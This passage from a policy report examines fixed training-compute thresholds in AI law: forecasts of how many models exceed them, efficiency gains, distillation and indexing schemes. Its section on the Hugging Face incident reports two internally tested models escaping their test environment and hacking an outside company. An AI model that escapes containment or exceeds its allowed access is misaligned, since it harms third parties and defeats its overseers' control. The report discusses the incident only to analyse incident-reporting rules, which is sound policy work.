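Kumar and Manning tested the method by using it to reproduce the counts for 2020 to 2023. Every actual count was within the 90 per cent interval, though sometimes at its edge. By the end of 2023, for instance, 19 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and the method gave a median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44. They regard this as considerable evidence for their forecasts, but they had fitted the method to data from the same years, which makes the test easier to pass. The figure for 2024 is a somewhat better check, although they had set the size of that year's largest model from the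 data. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24.

Epoch AI starts its projection with the largest run instead of total compute. It multiplies investment by performance per dollar and training time, then estimates how many smaller models will accompany the largest one. The two forecasts are close for 2026, but Epoch AI's reaches 80 models above 10^26 a year earlier. Both rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

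Epoch AI also considered what would happen if investment stalled. In its conservative scenario, the most expensive computing cluster costs $30 billion in 2030 instead of $200 billion, and only three models a year come close to the largest. Even so, 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, compared with 235 in the median scenario and 528 in the most aggressive one. So the count would keep rising for years after growth at the frontier slowed.

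### What the actual counts leave out

Epoch AI's latest itemised list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that are probably below the limit but might exceed it. The total for mid-2025 could be as high as 55, or higher if Epoch AI missed any models. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of that year was 45. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the European limit in the following months.

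Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may infer a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-v2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An error of that size can easily put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

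Companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outsiders generally overestimated the company's compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he concluded that several of them were probably below 10^26. If others made similar errors, public estimates may overcount the models above the Californian and New York limits.

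Other errors make the counts too low. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 156 were notable enough for the database behind the forecasts, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Almost every model near the frontier is notable, so the problem is small for a limit that only the leaders exceed. As 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leaders, the database will omit more of the models above it.

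Forecasts of how many models will exceed a fixed compute limit can be very uncertain. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give forecasts ranging from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

The number of models above a limit also differs from the number that a law covers. The law could cover fewer, because some models are available only in China and some video generators may not count as general-purpose models under the AI Act. It could also cover more, because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have duties of their own, and Epoch AI counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer releases.

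### When a growing count is a problem

A limit meant to identify the leading systems becomes too broad as the number of models above it grows. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute limits to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. By that standard, 10^25 FLOP already covers too many, including older models that they think probably pose no systemic risk. They proposed raising the European limit to 10^26. By Kumar and Manning's medians, 24 models exceed 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 23 exceeded 10^25 at the end of 2024, so the change would return the count to about its level two years earlier.

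The problem is more pressing because the regulator has few staff. In August 2026 the European AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine their providers, but the unit responsible had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models is right, and the Act covers most of them, each member of staff has about two models to watch. Even if the unit concentrated on new releases, each person would have about one model a year.

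Smaller developers may also face compliance costs that lawmakers intended for the leaders. Sacks made this objection in November to a proposed American limit of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that large companies can absorb them more easily. The falling price of a training run supports his objection, because it lets smaller companies reach the limit. But McCandlish said that Anthropic had proposed the limit only for large developers, and that it expected the change to affect its own models more than most other companies'. A revenue limit like California's can also spare small companies the heavier duties, even if the compute limit is low.

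The number of models can also overstate the number of companies affected. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of them. A company that has set up tests and incident reports for one model can reuse much of that work for the next, although a regulator that wants to examine each model will have more work as the number of models grows.

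If a limit is meant to identify dangerous systems and every model above it is dangerous, a growing count isn't a fault in the limit. A hundred such models need more oversight than ten, so the regulator would need more staff. Raising the limit instead would reduce the regulator's workload but not the danger. Officials have to test the models to find out whether they are dangerous.

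## Why do powerful models fall below the same limit?

A fixed compute limit can cover too many models and still miss some of the most capable ones. Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California and New York's limit of 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives related data. According to backslashN, who quotes from it, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. California's total includes those stages too, so Anthropic's low figures do not result from leaving out compute that the law counts.

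Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. He thinks the stronger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. If so, California's law still covers Anthropic, because training one model above the limit makes a company a frontier developer under the definitions reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*. But duties attached to a particular frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report when it is released, would not apply to the Opus models below the limit. The law would not cover a rival at all if it trained equally capable models, each with less than 10^26 operations.

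### Anthropic's lower limit

According to IT之家, McCandlish argued that a limit of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models. He said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still considered compute important, but wanted regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

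When Anthropic supported California's law, it described the threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026, it has proposed 10^25 FLOP. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply only to models above that threshold from companies that earn more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt however much compute it used, which answers much of David Sacks's objection on behalf of smaller companies. The bill he criticised in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), may have differed from the published proposal. A small company's model could be just as dangerous as Anthropic's, however, and the proposal would not cover it.

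Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it does, a limit of 10^26 favours it, because a competitor would have to exceed the limit to match a model that Anthropic could train below it. Anthropic's argument is more credible because the rule it is asking for would remove some of this advantage.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish's main example is weaker. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered none of California's disclosure rules. McCandlish attributed this to the law's reliance on the 10^26 limit.

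State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The compute limit may have played a part, but the threshold's harm requirements are another possible explanation. Under the statute, a developer has to report losing control of a frontier model only if someone died or was injured. It also has to report a model that deceives it to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody could fail both tests even if the models had used 10^27 FLOP.

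OpenAI's proposed amendments concern other gaps. The company asked California to cover models during training and evaluation, and to define serious incidents as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's own recommendations, which include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of development.

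GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI did notify the authorities in Europe, where the limit is 10^25. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the incident reportable there, but warns that future incidents may not be. This is consistent with McCandlish's account, but European law also has different reporting rules. Without knowing how much compute was used to train the two models, outsiders can't tell whether a lower limit in California would have made a difference.

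### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Developers improve algorithmic efficiency by changing the design of the network, choosing better data or adjusting the training procedure. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first required *C* operations requires the following after *t* years:

C(t) = C ÷ g^t

With a threefold efficiency gain each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP needs about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 10^25 after two years and a month.

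The threefold figure is close to an older estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Its interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time corresponds to gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Later estimates differ. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain over the period for large models, or about 2.2-fold a year. For small models, they found a gain of less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year.

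| Gain per year | Basis | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold | Requirement after four years, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper bound for small models | 5.5 years | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2.2-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 2.9 years | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Close to Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1.7 years | 4 × 10^23 |

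After four years, the highest result is almost 50 times the lowest, so a regulator that picked the wrong row could set its limit far too high or too low.

The evidence from 2026 suggests faster progress, but it is hard to convert into a yearly rate. Nesov estimates that new pretraining methods introduced that year made compute about three times as effective. By his guesses, a model as good as Fable 5.0, which may have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would now need about 10^26. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But errors also fall when a developer uses more compute, so this doesn't isolate the effect of better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the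 evaluation group METR who thought that efficiency gains made up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 FLOP limit in October 2023, and Anthropic proposed lowering it to 10^25 about two years and eight months later. The lower limit would correspond to the same capability if efficiency had improved about 2.4-fold a year. At threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need only about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, so even 10^25 would be too high. But nobody had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so officials could not have known which capability they were choosing.

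### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found such different rates for large and small models because some improvements help larger training runs more. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with compute.

Suppose a new method saves no compute for a model that took 10^21 FLOP with the old one, but the factor by which it cuts compute doubles with every tenfold increase from there. A model that took 10^23 FLOP now needs a quarter as much, and one that took 10^26 needs one thirty-second, or about 3 × 10^24. A regulator that tested the method only on small runs of about 10^23 FLOP would measure a fourfold gain and lower its limit from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^25, which is eight times too high for the capability it wanted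 to cover.

Extrapolating from large runs can instead overestimate how fast the compute requirement falls. Once a capability needs only 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, improvements that work best at large scale reduce the requirement less. The first tenfold fall might take two years and the next much longer, so a limit that kept falling at the initial rate would start to cover harmless models. Scale-dependent improvements also favour the companies with the most compute, which slows the spread of their models' abilities to smaller developers.

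### What a training total leaves out

Even two models trained in the same year with equal compute can differ widely in capability. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming or maths problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. In Kaplan's data, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were also nearly equal at prediction, and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3 but scored only 137.

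These comparisons measure prediction error, not FLOP, so they don't show how much compute reinforcement learning added to each model's training total. The law counts that compute, but if a developer uses as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total only doubles, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the legal limits. A model pretrained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 8 × 10^25, still below the Californian limit, however much its abilities had improved.

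A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. The small model learns from worked answers instead of learning the same skills from raw text. Suppose the larger model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one takes 2 × 10^25, including the compute used to produce the answers. The smaller model may have much of the larger one's ability in some areas, but its training total is far below 10^26 FLOP. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5.

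The laws only partly cover distillation. A recital to the EU AI Act mentions the generation of synthetic data, which would include the larger model's answers. But neither the recital nor California's definition mentions the compute used to train the larger model. This matters less when one company makes both models, since a regulator may already have examined the larger one. But if another company trains a smaller model on the larger one's public answers, the regulator may never learn that the smaller model exists.

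Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model compute for longer on each question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying several solutions and keeping the best. A model performs roughly two operations (FLOP) per parameter, or adjustable number, for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. If it uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 2 × 10^16. The longer attempt uses a hundred times as much computation and may solve much harder problems, but it doesn't change the model's training total. That total could be 10^25 FLOP, which equals half a billion of the longer attempts.

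So a user with enough money can get better results from a model than its developer did in testing. To account for this, a regulator would have to consider how people run the model, which can change daily after release.

The total can also overstate capability. Developers often train a small model on so much data that the same FLOP could have produced a larger, more capable model. They do this because a small model is cheaper to run. Nesov thinks some recent Claude models may have been trained this way.

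### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly against these limits in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that lawmakers had little evidence for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She also pointed to small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B, released less than a year earlier.

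That example is weaker evidence against compute limits than it first appears. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. Llama 3 8B's training on about 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, and Falcon 180B's on 3.5 trillion took about 3.8 × 10^24. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. Training compute was a better guide to performance than size, though the better model still used less of it.

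Hooker's objections are strongest against laws that base a developer's duties on a compute threshold alone. A regulator that uses compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler advise, can examine a model above the threshold and exempt it if it turns out to be harmless.

But the second look can correct the filter only when it selects a harmless model. If the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody examines it. Someone who defends compute as a filter should therefore prefer a low limit and accept that the regulator will spend time on many harmless models. The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 helps, but the Commission has to learn about the model some other way.

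Monitoring schemes that rely on finding large groups of chips face the same problem. backslashN worries that low training compute totals weaken proposals for international agreements. One of them, Plan A, would allow researchers to publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the plan assumed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster may be enough to train it. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they appear only in models trained with well over 10^26 FLOP, governments have more time, though efficiency gains will shorten it.

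### Limits that move apart

Better methods help both the leading developers and everyone behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the benefit to the leaders the performance effect and the benefit to the others the access effect. A leading developer can build a more capable model with the compute it already has, and usually adds more compute as well. A smaller developer can reach a capability that previously only the leaders could afford.

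Suppose one regulator wants to cover the leading models and another wants to cover models with a particular capability. Both start with a limit of 10^25 FLOP, when the largest training run uses 10^26. The first keeps its limit at a tenth of the largest run, which grows 4.5-fold a year. The second divides its limit by three each year to match gains in algorithmic efficiency.

| Years later | Limit for leading systems (FLOP) | Limit for a constant capability (FLOP) | Ratio |
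|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 180 |
| 3 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | about 2,500 |

If the trends were much slower, with the largest run doubling and efficiency improving 1.5-fold each year, the ratio would still reach 27 after three years.

A limit left at 10^25 FLOP stops serving either regulator's purpose. Two years later, it covers a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, although the leader has used almost 70 times as much. It also misses a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even though that model can do what took 10^25 FLOP at the start.

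The limit becomes hard to enforce as it falls. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $37 million in mid-2026, by the estimates in the previous section. If chips' performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year and methods improve threefold each year, the same capability will cost less than $2 million two years later. Universities and small companies could afford that, and officials would have to find them among thousands of other buyers of computing time.

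Anthropic's disclosure also complicates a limit that rises with the largest training runs. A company can lead in capability without leading in compute, so such a limit could miss some of the best models. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a limit at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25. A Claude model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the limit, even if it outperformed most of the models above it. To include such a model, a regulator would have to lower a limit it had designed to follow the leaders.

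In recent proposals, Erben and colleagues would raise Europe's limit to 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic wants American lawmakers to lower theirs from 10^26 to 10^25.

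## Can revision or automatic indexing keep a fixed limit current?

By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York still had the training-compute limits they first adopted, although governments, researchers and companies had asked for limits to be raised or lowered. The European Commission can change the EU's limit without new legislation, but the two states would each have to pass a law. Lawmakers could avoid repeated revisions by writing a formula into the law that adjusts the limit automatically each year. But if the United States had raised its 2023 limit of 10^26 fourfold a year, roughly the growth rate researchers were then reporting, it would have reached 6.4 × 10^27 by 2026, far above the largest publicly known training run.

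### Who can change each number

| Limit | Who can change it | How | Changes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | None |
| EU, coverage of single models | European Commission | Decision to add a model below the limit or release one above it | Commission gave the criteria for adding models low priority in 2026 |
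| California, 10^26 operations | State legislature | New statute, informed by yearly recommendations | None; first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, 10^26 operations | State legislature | New statute | None |
| US executive order, 10^26 operations | Secretary of Commerce | Regulation, after consulting other departments | None before President Trump revoked the order |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it more than doubles in six months, so a new limit could be out of date by a factor of two by the time it takes effect. Some increases in the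 MTOPS limits of the 1990s could take effect only after a similar delay.

The European Commission has said that it may adjust the threshold or add others so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models, which implies a rising limit. Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with "the most advanced" ones but gives no date. They argue that if lawmakers had meant the leading models of a particular year, the Act would have named the year for legal certainty.

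Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but in April Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update. In July, EU lawmakers amended other parts of the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The limit was still 10^25 in October, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026).

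The Commission has therefore had the power to change the number for more than two years, and two of the largest member states want it to. The procedure takes months, but the Act sets no deadline for starting it. Officials may also have good reasons to wait, since a company that has just built a compliance programme around one number gains little from a new number. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Office was still taking stock of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and presented this work to an advisory forum.

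The European Commission can also correct the limit's mistakes one model at a time. According to *Recital 111*, it should be able to designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the limit. The criteria include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users and the model's access to tools. A provider whose model exceeds the limit can argue, when notifying the Commission, that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

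These powers suit a limit that misclassifies a few models. Using them to correct a limit that covers dozens of models too many would take a lot of work, because officials have to consider each provider's arguments separately. The Commission also seems to have made little use of its power to add models. In February 2026, it gave low priority to the criteria for designating them, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

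California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and each year after, whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. It must also consider any similar federal threshold.

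The legislature then has to pass a bill. California statutes normally take effect the January after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would usually change the limit no earlier than January 2028. At past rates, the largest training runs would grow four- to fivefold in that time. The department may also find it hard to decide whether to raise or lower the limit. The growth of the largest runs is a reason to raise it, but if Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models below 10^26, the limit may have to fall to cover models at the frontier.

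New York's lawmakers have revised their law once without changing the compute threshold. The bill they passed in June 2025 covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The March 2026 version keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost condition with California's test of $500 million in company revenue.

President Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26 for models, but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order four months later. No federal statute yet sets a compute limit for models. The federal proposal that David Sacks criticised in autumn 2026 would set one at 10^25, the figure Anthropic supports. The proposed ban on Blackwell chip sales would last 18 months, which would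 give Congress a date by which to reconsider it.

### Reviews on a timetable

A law can require regular reviews without fixing their outcome. Heim and Koessler thought American officials should review their limit at least every couple of months. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the limit every six months, taking into account how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient methods have become.

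A limit also has to last until the next review. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, Erben and colleagues calculate that a regulator on a six-month cycle should allow for it to double between reviews. If the right limit were 10^26 at the start of the period and 2 × 10^26 at the end, the regulator could set a limit of about 1.4 × 10^26, which would be somewhat too high at first and somewhat too low by the end.

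Companies need notice too, because a training run takes two to six months and a developer could otherwise start under one limit and finish under another. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish a non-binding range for the next limits, based on the trend in compute. They also suggest a minimum period between changes and an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs.

Their advice is not entirely consistent. They recommend the six-monthly reviews in their summary, but in their detailed analysis they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body, whose staff would build up expertise and could respond faster. Such a body could also surprise companies with a change at any time. The two ideas are compatible if the staff monitor the evidence continuously but normally change the number only on set dates.

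Every review gives interested parties another chance to influence the result. Companies can choose what to disclose and when, and governments can press for a limit that suits local developers, as France and Germany have done. A formula that adjusts the limit every year would remove most of these chances, but it would be set in advance, without the information a review could have provided.

### A yearly growth factor

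If lawmakers start with a limit L₀ and multiply it by *g* each year, the limit after *t* years is:

L(t) = L₀ × g^t

In the table, the limit starts at 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and rises fourfold a year. The other columns show the limit needed to keep the same distance from the leading systems if their training compute grew threefold or fivefold a year instead.

| Year | Limit in law, raised fourfold a year | Limit needed with threefold growth | Limit needed with fivefold growth |
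|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2024 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2025 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2026 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 |

With threefold growth, the fourfold rule makes the legal limit 2.4 times too high by 2026, so it misses some models it should cover. With fivefold growth, the limit is about half as high as it should be and covers too many models. An unchanged limit would be much less accurate: 27 times too low in the first case and 125 times too low in the second. But the fourfold rule's errors compound, and after six years its limit would be 5.6 times too high with threefold growth and 3.8 times too low with fivefold growth.

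The public record suggests that even threefold annual growth was too fast. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and public estimates of today's largest runs range from 5 × 10^26 to 10^27. That is growth of 2.3 to 2.8 times a year, though the true rate could be higher if companies have kept larger runs secret. A legislator relying on the best research of 2023 or 2024 would have chosen a factor of four or five, and by 2026 the law might have applied to nobody.

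The starting point contributes to this result. In 2023, a limit of 10^26 was above every existing model. Leading models can catch up with a fixed limit, as Grok-3 did in February 2025 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, but an indexed limit keeps rising ahead of them. The fourfold rule would have raised the limit to about 6.3 × 10^26 by that month, leaving Grok-3 below it. Lawmakers who want to index a limit therefore have to start below the leading models. Even Europe's limit of 10^25, if indexed the same way from December 2023, would now be 6.4 × 10^26, slightly above the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

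A limit tied to danger would have to fall each year as algorithms become more efficient. Researchers know the rate of these efficiency gains even less well than the growth rate of training compute. After three years, the lowest and highest estimates of the yearly efficiency gain imply limits that differ 19-fold, while threefold and fivefold yearly growth in training compute imply limits that differ less than fivefold.

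### A limit in money

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whether they rented or owned their chips. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure. The dollar figure would have followed California's consumer price index, so it would have protected small companies whatever compute figure the agency chose.

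A limit set in dollars automatically allows more FLOP each year, because computation gets cheaper. By the equipment-cost estimates given earlier, $100 million paid for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in mid-2023 and 2.7 × 10^26 in mid-2026. But the leaders' budgets grow much faster, by 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI. A limit that equalled the leader's whole training budget when it was set would be about 2 per cent of that budget three years later. A limit fixed in FLOP at the leader's training compute would fall to less than 1 per cent of it over the same period. Adjusting the dollar limit for consumer prices, which usually rise by a few per cent a year, would make little difference.

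Market prices also make it harder to predict which models the limit will cover. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, which takes about 70 million chip-hours. The run costs $210 million at $3 an hour and $140 million at $2, so the law covers the model at either price. At $1.40, the run costs $98 million and the model is exempt. The same run could be exempt one month and covered the next if a shortage pushed prices up. A developer that used 8-bit arithmetic would need half as many chip-hours, so its run would be exempt at any price below about $2.85.

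Spending is a good measure of which companies can afford to comply, but it tracks danger poorly because cheaper chips and better methods both reduce the cost of a capability. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message, where he wrote that smaller, specialised models could become as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

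California and New York later adopted revenue limits, which identify rich companies more directly. A company can also look up its revenue more easily than it can estimate the market price of its own chips. But a revenue limit does not measure anything about the model, and neither state's $500 million limit rises automatically.

### An index of hardware prices or efficiency

A regulator could instead publish an index of how much computation a dollar buys and raise the FLOP limit in proportion. With gains of 49 per cent a year, a limit of 10^26 would rise to 3.3 × 10^26 after three years. This has the same effect as a constant dollar limit, but developers wouldn't have to work out prices themselves and would know the FLOP limit for the whole year.

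The regulator would have to choose which chips, prices and arithmetic to include. The price of the H100 alone varied by a factor of two in mid-2023. Chipmakers and cloud companies would also supply much of the data.

Such an index keeps the cost of reaching the limit constant, and so roughly the kind of company that can reach it, but it doesn't keep danger constant. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware doesn't change the risk from a model trained with a given amount of compute and only lets more people train one. They therefore think Article 51(3) of the AI Act may rest on a misunderstanding, since it lists "increased hardware efficiency" beside algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the limit.

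An index that combined hardware prices with algorithmic efficiency would not suit a limit meant to identify leading systems or one meant to identify dangerous ones. If officials multiplied the limit by 1.49 each year for cheaper hardware and divided it by three for better methods, it would fall by about half a year, from 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. That would be too low to single out the leading systems and, on the same assumptions, more than three times too high to track a constant capability.

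An index of algorithmic efficiency alone suits a limit meant to contain danger, but officials would need a way to measure efficiency. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using broad capability tests. They want governments to be able to halt training runs that exceed a compute limit. An expert panel would adjust the limit whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. For example, if a score that once took 10^26 FLOP now took 4 × 10^25, the panel could lower the limit to 4 × 10^25.

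Al Ramiah and colleagues don't trust such tests to show directly which models are dangerous, because testers can't look for dangers they haven't thought of. They consider the tests good enough to show how far compute requirements have fallen, provided the panel leaves a large safety margin. They have not settled which tests to use, and the choice matters because a new method may halve the compute needed for programming without reducing the compute needed for biology.

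Erben and colleagues add that efficiency experiments at the scale of the leading models are prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They ask whether regulators could pay for targeted experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. They would lower the limit only as a last resort, because a lower limit also covers old models trained with less efficient methods. The new limit of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would cover a 2023 model that used 5 × 10^25, although the model was no more capable than before. The law could exempt models from before a certain date, but that would make it more complicated.

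### Mergers and banks

American merger law shows how well an index can work. Companies have to notify the government before large mergers, and Congress set the minimum size of deal at $15 million in 1976. It left the figure alone for more than two decades and then raised it to $50 million in a law of 2000. The same law told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust the figure each year by this formula:

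new threshold = $50 million × (latest gross national product ÷ gross national product in fiscal 2003)

The first adjustment, in 2005, set the threshold at $53.1 million, and the threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, an average rise of about 4.5 per cent a year. It has fallen twice, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010 and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, each time after a recession had shrunk national output. The commission didn't have to decide whether a lower threshold was desirable, and merging companies had no official to lobby about either change.

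This works partly because government statisticians measure national output and no merging company can noticeably change it. Training compute has no comparable statistic, only outsiders' estimates that depend on what companies disclose. The economy also grows slowly, so if the commission missed a year's adjustment, the threshold would be about 5 per cent too low. If training compute grew as it did in the early 2020s, a compute limit for leading systems would be too low by a factor of four or five after a year.

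The merger threshold also determines only which deals companies must report, and officials can still challenge a smaller merger that harms competition. Similarly, the European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. An indexed compute limit would need to be paired with a similar power.

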